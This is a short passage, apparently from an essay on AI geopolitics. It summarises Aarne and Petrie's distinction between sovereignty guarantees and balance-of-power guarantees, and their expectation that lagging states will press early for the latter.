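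A rival might also want more than a promise about its survival. Aarne and Petrie distinguish these "sovereignty guarantees" from guarantees that preserve the balance of power, for example by capping computing power, sharing the best models or giving each side a veto. A leading state would much prefer to guarantee only sovereignty, because it could keep its lead. But a state that accepted this guarantee could fall far behind before anyone knew which new weapons to prohibit, and then have little left to bargain with. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect that lagging states may press for a balance-of-power guarantee early, while they still have the military and economic strength to get one.
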